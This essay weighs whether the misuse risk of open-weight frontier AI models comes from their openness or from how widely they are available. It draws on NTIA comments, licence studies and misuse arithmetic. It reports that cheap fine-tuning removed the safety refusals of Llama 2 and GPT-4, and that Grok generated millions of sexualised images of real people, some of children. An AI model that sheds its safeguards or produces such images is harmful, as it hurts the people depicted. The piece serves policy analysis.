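# Open-weight release of frontier AI models: does misuse risk depend on openness or on wide availability?

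## Model weights, ways of distributing them, and the argument about risk

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires during training, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface; these models are called closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights are published, so that anyone can download them and run the model on machines they choose. Recent examples are GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers.

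Since 2023 governments, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether publishing the weights of frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, helps people who want to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or building biological weapons. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. OpenAI nevertheless published two open-weight models in August 2025. Some argue that openness is the wrong thing to regulate, because closed models leak, thieves can steal them, competitors imitate them, and people misuse them through the services meant to control them.

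### What is in the file

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict what text comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer's software sets them during training. It runs the model on fragments of text, trillions of them for a large model, and after each batch it shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have given better predictions.

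The file of weights holds most of what the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Copying the file costs almost nothing. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at the common size of two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

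The hardware needed to run a model depends on its size. Small models work on a laptop, but the largest need racks of specialised chips, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives this as a reason to think that misuse of the very largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced actors.

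### Holding the weights and using a service

Someone who uses a closed model sends a request to the provider's computers and gets an answer back. The provider can therefore screen the request before the model processes it, screen the answer, keep a log, limit how much one customer asks for, close an account, or quickly replace the model with a repaired version. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) states that monitoring, classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests) and user bans all require control over access to the model, and that a developer cannot apply them universally once the weights are public.

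Many legitimate users want this same loss of control. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on confidential records without sending them to an outside company. Researchers can examine the model's internals, and a business can build on a version that no provider will change or retire.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the weights includes the effects of that training. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on new data. It takes a tiny fraction of the effort of training from scratch, and people mostly use it for harmless purposes, such as teaching a model a language that its original data barely covered. But it can also remove a model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's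 Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which slightly blurs the boundary between open and closed models. Zhan and colleagues used this route to strip protections from OpenAI's GPT-4. The provider can still change such a service or shut it off, but the developer can't do either to a downloaded copy that someone has modified, and that person can pass the modified version on.

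### How a model reaches people

Hosted access means using a model through a service whose operator keeps the weights. The level of access varies. A chat application exposes very little, a programming interface (API) lets customers build the model into their own software, and an API with fine-tuning also lets them change its behaviour.

With a gated download, the developer or a hosting platform gives the weights only to applicants it approves. Researchers might have to describe their project and sign an agreement not to pass the weights on. Once they have the file, only that agreement keeps them from sharing it. A stricter variant keeps the weights in an isolated computing environment, where researchers can work on them but can't take a copy, though this requires a lot of computing and staff time.

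An open download has no such check. The developer usually posts the file on a platform such as Hugging Face, which can attach warnings to it, restrict it later or take it down. Some developers don't use a platform, as when the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Its designers built it so that no single party could control it.

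Weights can also get out without the developer's consent, through a leak or a theft. A leak makes them public, but a thief may keep them secret, leaving the public, including anyone who might prepare defences against the model, without access to it. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but that nobody can reverse this.

A licence, the legal permission attached to a file, is separate from any of these routes. It can be generous or strict however many people hold a copy. "Open source", as the Open Source Initiative has defined it for software for about twenty-five years, means that anyone may read, change, redistribute and use the work for any purpose. Most of the models that journalists call open source do not meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licence conditions and come without the training code, so the *International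 AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as open-weight. Anyone can download such a model even though it is not openly licensed, and after a leak thousands of people may hold a file without any licence.

### The question the US government asked

The distinction between openness and availability became a policy question through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with "dual-use foundation models" whose weights were "widely available", for example through public posting on the internet. It did not mention licences. Dual-use foundation models were, roughly, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that show, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public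 and report back, and the work fell to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy.

In February 2024, NTIA published a consultation titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA acknowledged that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had a clear definition, and that it needed more information on how the two were related. It first asked how to define them, including whether weights should be presumed widely available once 10,000 entities held them, once a million did, or only when they were openly published. It then asked whether the weights of models similar to those closed at the time were likely to become widely available anyway. NTIA also asked whether there was any way to regain control over weights that had become widely available "either inadvertently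 or purposely", so the consultation covered leaks as well as releases.

For convenience, the agency called every model with widely available weights an "open foundation model", which merged the two ideas it had just asked the public to separate. Its final report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), kept the term and defined such a model as one whose weights "have been released openly to the public". Read literally, that definition fits a leaked model badly, although a leak can give just as many people the weights.

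NTIA received 332 written comments. In its comment, Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing models, said that "open" and "widely available" are distinct terms and that each needs its own definition. On its account, openness depends on how much outsiders can access, including the training data and the conditions of development as well as the weights. Wide availability depends on who can get the model and how varied a group they are. Either can exist without the other. A gated release can reach a diverse set of researchers without reaching many people, and an API backed by large computing resources can make a model available to a huge public while the weights stay private.

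GitHub (2024), the code-hosting company, reserved "open source" for models whose licence allows free use, change and redistribution. It said that these models bring particular benefits, but that widely available weights pose similar risks with or without such a licence.

In July 2024 NTIA recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them for now, because it judged that the evidence did not yet establish what risk they add beyond that of closed models and other technology. Executive Order 14110, which had prompted NTIA's work, did not last much longer. In January 2025 a new presidential order (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to identify any actions they had taken under the earlier order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The question of definition remained open.

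### The argument in four steps

Several of the comments to NTIA contain parts of an argument that regulators should stop treating openness as the dividing line. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. Licence terms do not stop people who intend harm.
2. Closed weights, or something equivalent to them, can become available without the developer's consent, through leak, theft or imitation.
3. Hosted access already permits misuse.
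4. So rules should not turn on whether a model is open.

Premise 1 rests on the idea that someone planning a crime is unlikely to be put off by breaching a contract. NTIA remarked that licences with behavioural conditions can be hard to enforce. Not every defender of open release would put the point so strongly. Meta's comment, for example, counted the prohibited uses in its licence as part of what made its releases responsible.

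Meta (2024), however, states premise 2 most plainly. It wrote that closed models "create an illusion of security", since weights may get out through security lapses, leaks or extraction attacks, in which an attacker reconstructs parts of a model from its answers. Hugging Face added imitation as another route, noting that every prominent closed model of recent years was soon followed by a comparable open one. Its example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available only through an API in 2021 but had two open-weight counterparts, BLOOM and Meta's OPT, by the end of 2022. In imitation, unlike a leak or theft, someone else trains a different set of weights that can do much the same things.

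Premise 3 depends on the controls around hosted models being weak. Hugging Face observed that APIs can extend a model's reach "even to malicious actors", and that determined users easily get around blocks. GitHub wrote that the prompt filters and monitoring common in proprietary systems sometimes fail to catch malicious use, such as misinformation and harmful code.

Meta asked the government to focus on how responsibly developers deploy their models, open or closed, rather than on whether they publish the weights. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank, likened limits on open models to past attempts to restrict encryption and predicted that such limits would slow innovation and do little to reduce the risk. Most of these commenters had a stake in the outcome. Meta was publishing its Llama models at the time, and GitHub and Hugging Face host models published by others.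 These interests don't make the premises false, but they are a reason to examine each premise separately, as the following sections do.

### Three readings of the conclusion

Step 4 is ambiguous because "open" can refer to a licence or to the fact that anyone can get the file. Suppose a model is good enough at finding software flaws to help a criminal break into a company's network, and consider five cases. In the first, the developer posts the weights under a licence that permits everything. In the second, it posts the same file under a licence that forbids illegal use. In the third, it keeps the file private, but an employee puts a copy on a file-sharing network. In the fourth, a single gang steals a copy and tells nobody. In the fifth, the weights stay secure, but the developer's online service answers nearly any request.

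On the weak reading, the conclusion is only that the licence doesn't affect the risk of misuse. Posting weights under a permissive licence is as dangerous as posting them under a restrictive one, so a regulator worried about misuse should treat them the same. This reading depends only on premise 1. It is roughly GitHub's position, and it leaves a government free to restrict both kinds of posting.

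The middle reading holds that misuse risk depends on wide availability, however it came about. This reading relies on Premise 2. It puts the leak with the two deliberate postings, because in all three cases a large and varied public ends up with the file, while the gang's private copy and the careless service are lesser problems. A person who accepts this reading might well want stricter rules for releases, since posting the weights is the surest way to make them widely available. They would also want closed developers to guard their files, since a rule that covers only deliberate release does not cover the leak.

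On the strong reading, even wide availability is not decisive, because one capable criminal group with a stolen copy, or one badly guarded service, is enough for serious harm. On this view, rules should depend on what a model can do and how well its holder protects it, with no special treatment for published weights. This requires a demanding form of premise 3, in which the misuse that gets past a provider's controls is comparable to what an open download would allow, so it is not enough that some people misuse hosted models.

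GitHub granted that malicious use of widely available models poses some additional risk, particularly from individuals and groups that could never train such a model themselves. Hugging Face said that a downloadable model can be riskier than an API when the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the service does not offer, software can easily recognise malicious content, and the service's safeguards withstand basic attempts at evasion. How often those conditions hold is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, fraud and pathogen design.

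## What a licence can and cannot prevent

The weak reading depends only on premise 1, the claim that licence terms do not stop people who intend harm. Testing that claim means examining what the terms require of users and what happens when someone ignores them.

### What different licences ask for

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from ordinary software, allow any use, commercial or not. They require only that anyone who redistributes the work include the licence text and keep the copyright and attribution notices. DeepSeek published its R1 model under MIT. Meta, after years of writing its own licences, chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it released in August 2026. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the British organisation OpenUK, calling the licence a "true open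 source licence". Brock added that the model isn't fully open source, because Meta did not release the training data or code.

Behavioural-use licences list forbidden purposes, typically including malware, deception and anything illegal. Lawyers and researchers proposed them in 2018. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories using them by the end of 2023, including that of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had one with behavioural clauses and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

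Meta's Llama licences combine such a list with commercial terms. A person accepts the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking a button, or by using or distributing the model. They may copy, change and redistribute the model if they pass the agreement on and display the words "Built with Llama". A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out has to ask Meta for a separate licence. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military use, malware and the removal of safety measures. If a user breaches the agreement, Meta can terminate it, and the user must then delete the files.

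Research-only licences rule out commercial use. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* puts the first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, in this group. Some recent Chinese licences allow most commercial use and charge only the biggest resellers. According to Huxiu's article *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), anyone may download and modify Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and sell products built on it. But a firm that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the threshold is $50 million.

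A developer can combine any of these licences with a gated download. On Hugging Face, the default setting approves everyone who agrees to share their contact details, unless the developer switches on manual review. Meta reviews applications for Llama, which can take a few days. The company also turns people down. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the Hugging Face user hallowheart wrote that Meta had refused them access to an image model, and gave their affiliation as the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. But Llama's licence lets every approved user redistribute the weights, so an applicant whom Meta rejects can look for a copy that somebody else has posted.

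### Two identical files

If a developer releases the same weights under both the MIT licence and a licence that forbids crime, military use and large-scale resale, the two files are identical. They give the same answers, run on the same machines and lose their refusals after the same fine-tuning. The licences differ only in the legal claims they give the developer against someone who downloads the weights.

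This difference matters little to a criminal. Fraud and hacking are illegal whatever the licence, so the restricted licence only adds a breach of contract, which the developer would have to notice before enforcing it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Existing software can scan public code to detect that a project uses a certain model, but it is much worse at detecting what the project uses the model for.

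A developer who catches someone breaking its licence might still lose in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright law probably does not protect weights, since they are the functional output of a computation. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so without copyright there may be nothing to license. The developer could sue under contract law instead, but a contract binds only the people who made it, and some American courts refuse to enforce terms that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of late 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts on hosted services.

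Stable Diffusion is a test case for what a licence can prevent. Its licence terms almost always prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people have used it to make such images anyway, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that used open models for this purpose, under California's consumer-protection statutes. Those statutes apply equally to a model released under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use.

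California's AI Transparency Act requires AI-generated content to carry a hidden mark of its origin. Developers must require their licensees by contract to keep the marking function, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. If the model is a hosted service, the developer can close the licensee's account, but a licensee who has downloaded the weights still has a working copy after the licence is revoked.

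A foreign military has even less reason to worry about an American contract. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. The researchers had used 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a system for gathering and analysing intelligence that they hoped to extend to command decisions. In another paper, two employees of the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming. Meta responded that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized" and contrary to its policy.

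This is good evidence that Meta's ban did not stop the work, but much weaker evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not reveal whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the amount of military data "a drop in the ocean". It is also unclear which licence terms applied, because the article names Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first, research-only LLaMA. Even an effective ban might have changed little, since the researchers could have used Alibaba's Qwen models, which McDuff and colleagues list among the families without behavioural clauses.

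Meta has waived its ban on military use for users it approves of. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model for 'national security applications'* reports that Meta opened Llama to American agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. These organisations wanted permission because they have contracts and a reputation to protect, whereas the ChatBIT researchers apparently saw no need to ask for it.

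A large company, like the contractor, would have to sell access to the restricted file publicly and under its own name, and it has enough money to be worth suing. Huxiu reports that Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30% with DigitalOcean and Microsoft. The clause has not yet earned Moonshot any significant confirmed income, but it has brought large firms into negotiations. It exempts small firms by design. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent supplier of model output, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well under the threshold.

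The licence has limited importance for a platform that hosts the files. Hugging Face told NTIA that platforms write their rules about models rather than uses, and a platform can apply those rules whichever licence a model carries. The restricted licence gives the developer one more ground for complaint when somebody re-posts the weights without the terms.

### Terms that get lost on the way

The people who break licence terms are mostly ordinary programmers. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what they call licence drift, the loss of licence obligations as people build models from datasets and software from models. They collected the licence details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for software that uses any of about 9,000 of the more popular models, checking that the code loads the model and doesn't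 just mention it, and found 136,375 repositories.

Researchers judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a repository broke the model's licence. In 85% of these cases, a programmer had taken a model under an AI-specific licence with use restrictions and published the resulting software under a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the repositories built on such models kept an AI-specific licence.

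The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a violation. When the team applied the compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, the rate fell to 3.2%, mainly because those rules predate AI licences and don't require developers to pass on use restrictions. The team also compared licences without observing how people used the models. Someone who writes a recipe app around Llama and puts an MIT licence on their own code has probably not harmed anybody. The researchers' software could repair 86.4% of the conflicts just by suggesting a different licence, which points to carelessness more than bad faith.

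People neglect even the mildest licence obligations. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence and found that only 4.2% included the full licence text, though copying it in takes a minute. Of the applications built on models that did come with the proper notices, only 5.75% kept them. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the sample had both a licence text and a copyright notice for their own software.

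Sharing models without their licences weakens use restrictions in particular. A ban on military use reaches the fifth person to handle a model only if each of the previous four passed on the licence. Someone who downloads a renamed, fine-tuned copy with no agreement attached may never learn that the ban exists, and a court would probably not hold them to it.

### Where licences do make a difference

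The strongest argument for licences is that they can bind the companies that host a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so nearly everybody who uses it will do so through a hosting company, which is bound by Moonshot's licence. The conditions Huxiu describes are financial, but a similar clause could in principle require hosts to screen requests and close abusers' accounts, restoring some of the control a developer gives up by publishing the weights. It would not affect a well-funded group with its own chips, or anyone content with a model that fits on a laptop. Hosts could also avoid the clause by offering DeepSeek V4-Pro instead, which is available under the MIT licence.

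Licences may also affect how many firms and volunteers work on a model. A programmer who can use a model without consulting a lawyer is more likely to write tools for it, make compressed versions that run on cheaper machines, and keep them up to date. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Willison (2026) welcomed the model's "clean" licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama ones. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced support for the model in several widely used programs on the day of release. The Allen Institute for AI provides a clearer example of a licence shaping what others can build. McDuff and colleagues recount that it dropped the behavioural restrictions on its Dolma training data, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

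Restrictive terms have not kept popular models from spreading. Meta names twelve companies that host or distribute Llama, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and says there are many others. Kimi K3 was released in July 2026 with a resale clause, and *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists six overseas platforms and tools, including DigitalOcean, that supported it from the first day. These examples suggest that a model's quality matters more to hosts than its licence does, though they don't show how many more tools would have supported Llama under Apache 2.0.

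The remaining route is a takedown request, in which a developer with a restrictive licence asks a platform to remove copies that break its terms. A developer who chose the MIT licence has no such grounds, because it lets anyone re-post the file. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act provides a procedure for these requests, but it presupposes a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley expect it to be of limited help with weights. NTIA noted that the effect of takedown requests also depends on a model's size, since people are more likely to run large models in commercial data centres. Copies of a small model can remain on thousands of private drives after every platform has deleted it.

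Premise 1 therefore holds for criminals and hostile states, who have no reason to honour the terms. The developer usually cannot see the breach, and no developer had tested such terms in court by late 2024. Licences still have some bearing on misuse because they influence law-abiding companies, which help decide how easily everyone else, including people who intend harm, can get and run a model. That influence looks small for popular models, and it works by changing how available the model is. The licence also matters to developers because the EU exempts some openly licensed models from part of its AI rules. The risk of misuse, however, gives a government little reason to treat the two identical files differently. If it wants hosting companies to screen requests, it can require that by law for both. Henderson and Lemley recommend something close to this, arguing that statutes, rather than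 private terms, should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

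## What "widely available" means and how risk grows with it

If licences affect misuse mainly by changing how available a model is, the definition of "widely available" matters. NTIA had suggested possible thresholds of 10,000 or a million holders. In its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), SIIA, a trade association of about 375 software and information companies, chose neither and recommended weighing each model's risks and benefits together with the degree and kind of its openness. That is hard to turn into a rule, but a count of holders alone would be misleading because risk also depends on who they are. For example, a model held by 10,000 vetted hospital researchers is probably less dangerous than one held by fifty members of a hacking forum.

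### Holders, breadth and discovery

It is hard to establish even how many people and organizations have a model's weights. Download counts are the usual estimate, but one company's servers may download the same file many times, and anyone with a copy can pass it on without leaving a record.

Hugging Face asked NTIA to consider the "breadth" of access as well as its scale, because a more diverse group of holders, especially one that includes organisations with no ties to the developer, is more likely to find a model's flaws. But a varied public also contains more kinds of bad intent, and more people who have both the intent and the skill to act on it. Careful vetting can give a developer more help finding flaws without admitting many of these people, while an open download brings both.

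People also have to find the file. GitHub pointed out that anything posted on the internet is obscure by default, and that a model becomes widely available only once platforms, links and social media spread it. It suggested judging availability by how many software projects depend on a model, how much people discuss and link to it, and whether popular applications include it. This distinction between publication and wide availability is useful, but obscurity probably offers less protection than it seems to, because it mostly stops people who were not looking for the model. A criminal who wants a particular leaked model will search for it, or ask someone who has it.

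### The means to run it

Hugging Face also distinguished available weights from accessible ones, since a file is no use to someone without the computers or skill to run it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and co-authors from several other organisations developed the idea in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill they require) and utility (whether the model handles the language, type of media or length of text the user needs).

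Resourcing is the biggest obstacle for large models. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the eight Nvidia H200 chips needed to run DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000, excluding servers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 of chips in a compressed format and $300,000 at its original precision. The largest open-weight models have grown since then. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Running a model takes roughly 20% more memory than storing it, so Kimi K3 would need about 24 H200s, or nearly $770,000 of chips at the early-2025 price. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve that. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because chip prices change and newer chips hold more memory.

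Few individuals can spend that much, but a successful ransomware gang could. Renting the chips by the hour takes much less money, and Solaiman and colleagues note that criminals can abuse the free credits cloud companies give new customers. Someone who only wants answers can pay a company that hosts the model, although that company could then see the requests. DeepSeek also trained an eight-billion-weight model to imitate its R1, and this smaller model runs on a personal computer, so no hosting company sees the requests.

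A closed model can be more accessible than an open one if it is easier to use. Anybody can type into a chat window, whereas running a large set of weights means configuring servers. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a good interface helps malicious people with few computer skills just as it helps everyone else. They give the example of deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on an image model. Minors have used these apps against other minors.

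### Counting the attempts that get through

The number of users and the strength of a provider's controls pull in opposite directions, and a simple formula helps to compare them. The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates:

*unblocked misuse attempts = users × share with harmful intent × (1 − share blocked)*

Suppose that 100 million people use a closed model through its hosted service, and 100,000 people hold the weights of an equally capable open-weight model that has no safeguards. In both groups, one person in 10,000 wants to do harm and tries once. The hosted service receives 10,000 harmful requests and blocks 99% of them, so 100 get through. The holders of the weights make ten attempts, none of which is blocked. The hosted service therefore allows ten times as much misuse because it has a thousand times as many users, and it would have to block 99.9% of harmful requests to match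 the open-weight model's total.

Hugging Face made this point to NTIA, writing that even controlled risks can exceed those of open models because of the scale of deployment. The arithmetic holds as long as harmful intent is equally common in both groups, however common it is.

But malicious intent is unlikely to be equally common across channels, because people choose which one to use. GitHub, which was arguing against restrictions, acknowledged that malicious users whom filters stop or detect may move to lax providers, or build their own applications on open models if they can. The table shows what happens when some of the hosted service's 10,000 ill-intentioned customers switch to the unguarded weights.

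| Illustrative case | Unblocked attempts through the hosted service | Unblocked attempts with unguarded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal intent, 99% blocked | 100 | 10 |
| Equal intent, 99.9% blocked | 10 | 10 |
| 99% blocked, 1% of ill-intentioned customers switch | 99 | 110 |
| 99% blocked, 10% of them switch | 90 | 1,010 |

If only about 90 of the 10,000 switch, the unguarded weights account for more misuse than the service. Total misuse also rises, because each person who switches goes from a 1% chance of getting through to certainty. If a tenth of the 10,000 switch, the total rises from 110 successful attempts to 1,100. Would-be criminals gain more by switching when the service's safeguards are better.

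The main question is how many people would switch from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model, and the answer depends on the harm. Someone who wants a few fraudulent emails may never need to switch, and someone who can't afford the hardware can't switch unless a careless company hosts the model for them. There is also no reason to switch if the open model is much worse at the task.

Two other simplifications may make the hosted service look safer than it is. The formula counts one attempt per person, but a blocked user can rephrase the request. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the provider closed the account first. The formula also treats the share a provider blocks as fixed, but that share may fall as the service grows, since Solaiman and colleagues note that heavy traffic makes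 intervention expensive.

### When one success is enough

Adding up attempts makes sense for fraud or harassment, where twice as many incidents do roughly twice as much damage. For a harm such as the release of an engineered pathogen, what matters is whether anybody succeeds at all. If *k* people have the intent, the ability and unguarded access, and each has an independent chance *q* of succeeding, the probability of at least one success is

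*1 − (1 − q)^k*

(1 − *q*) is the chance that one capable actor fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* fail. If *q* is 1%, the risk is 1% with one capable actor, 9.6% with ten, 63% with a hundred and above 99% with 500.

The risk grows almost in proportion to the number of such actors, *k*, at first and then levels off. Cutting the number who have a dangerous model from 100 to 10 would therefore greatly reduce the risk, while cutting it from 5,000 to 500 would barely change it. Breadth can also matter more than the number of holders, because a million copies held by people who want homework help leave *k* at zero, while a single extra copy may raise it by one.

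The doubtful assumption is that the actors' chances of success are independent. They all use the same model, so if its advice about a crucial step is bad, it is bad for all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is useless for the purpose and a 50% chance that it gives each actor a 2% chance of success. Each actor's average chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds falls from 63% to 43%. A failed attempt might also alert the authorities and make the next one harder. Both effects make risk rise less steeply with the number of capable actors, but having fewer of them is still safer.

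### The middle and strong readings

These calculations mostly support the middle reading, which ties risk to wide availability, but that reading needs some revision. The relevant number is how many people with bad intentions can use the model without safeguards. This number can be small even when thousands of approved researchers hold the weights. It can also be large when only the company holds them, if its service answers nearly anything.

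On the strong reading, one stolen copy or one careless service is enough for serious harm, but the two cases differ. If a gang steals a copy, keeps it secret and has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, the risk is 1%. If a hundred such gangs can download the model, each with an independent 1% chance, the risk that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The single gang would need a 63% chance of success to be as dangerous. A state that stole a model might have far better odds than an ordinary gang, so theft could still matter greatly, but one secret copy is as dangerous as a public one only if the thief is that capable.

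The part of the claim about careless services holds up better. If the service in the example blocked only 50% of harmful requests, 5,000 would get through, far more than the unguarded weights accounted for in any row of the table. Few people would have a reason to switch to the weights. People have used both services and open weights to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, so we can use that harm to check whether this scenario is realistic.

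### Adapted copies of open image models

Open image models became popular with Stable Diffusion, which people could download from 2022. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied what users made from it and from Flux, a stronger open model released in August 2024. On Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, the study found 34,439 variants that were fine-tuned to depict a particular person and tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

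Making a variant takes little effort. Most uploaders used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. According to tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory are enough. Uploaders added nearly 2,400 variants in December 2024. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 variants built on Stable Diffusion and Flux that were examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

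These figures are counts of tools. Nobody knows how many images people made with them, because people ran the tools on their own machines. A single download might have produced thousands of images or none. The tools' purpose is also uncertain, because Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and relied on names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had "nude". But Civitai forbids sexual images of real people on its site, so uploaders had good reason to avoid such words, and some descriptions still hinted at sexual use.

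A fairly small group of accounts uploaded many of the variants. Of the 2,804 accounts, about half had uploaded just one variant, while a single account had uploaded 975. Platforms also made a difference. Hugging Face, which prohibits depicting people without their consent, had 11 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion in the sample, compared with 799 on Civitai. Civitai strictly prohibits photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making them. This supports GitHub's point about discovery, but only for people who depend on a platform. People who fine-tune a model themselves don't need one, and Hawkins and colleagues could not see what circulated in private groups.

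Defenders of open models also concede the most on this harm. SIIA, whose comment otherwise favoured openness, repeated the conclusion of a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues that, for intimate images, open models "pose considerable marginal risk at present".

### Grok and the hosted route

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Its image model runs on the company's own computers. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok, and X users could request an edit by replying to someone's photograph and tagging Grok. The edited image appeared publicly under the original post. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress other people surged.

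Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

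The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated a higher figure. It classified a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and counted men and children as well as women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, which scales up to about three million of the 4.6 million that Grok made. The organisation found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

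A third count, by the research group AI Forensics, drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. All three counts classified images by what they showed, not by whether the person shown had agreed, and their definitions included swimwear or similar clothing, so they include some pictures that harmed nobody. Even if a large share were excluded for this reason, a great many harmful images would remain.

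X restricted image requests to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images dropped sharply. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website went on making sexual content in private, so some users may have moved there.

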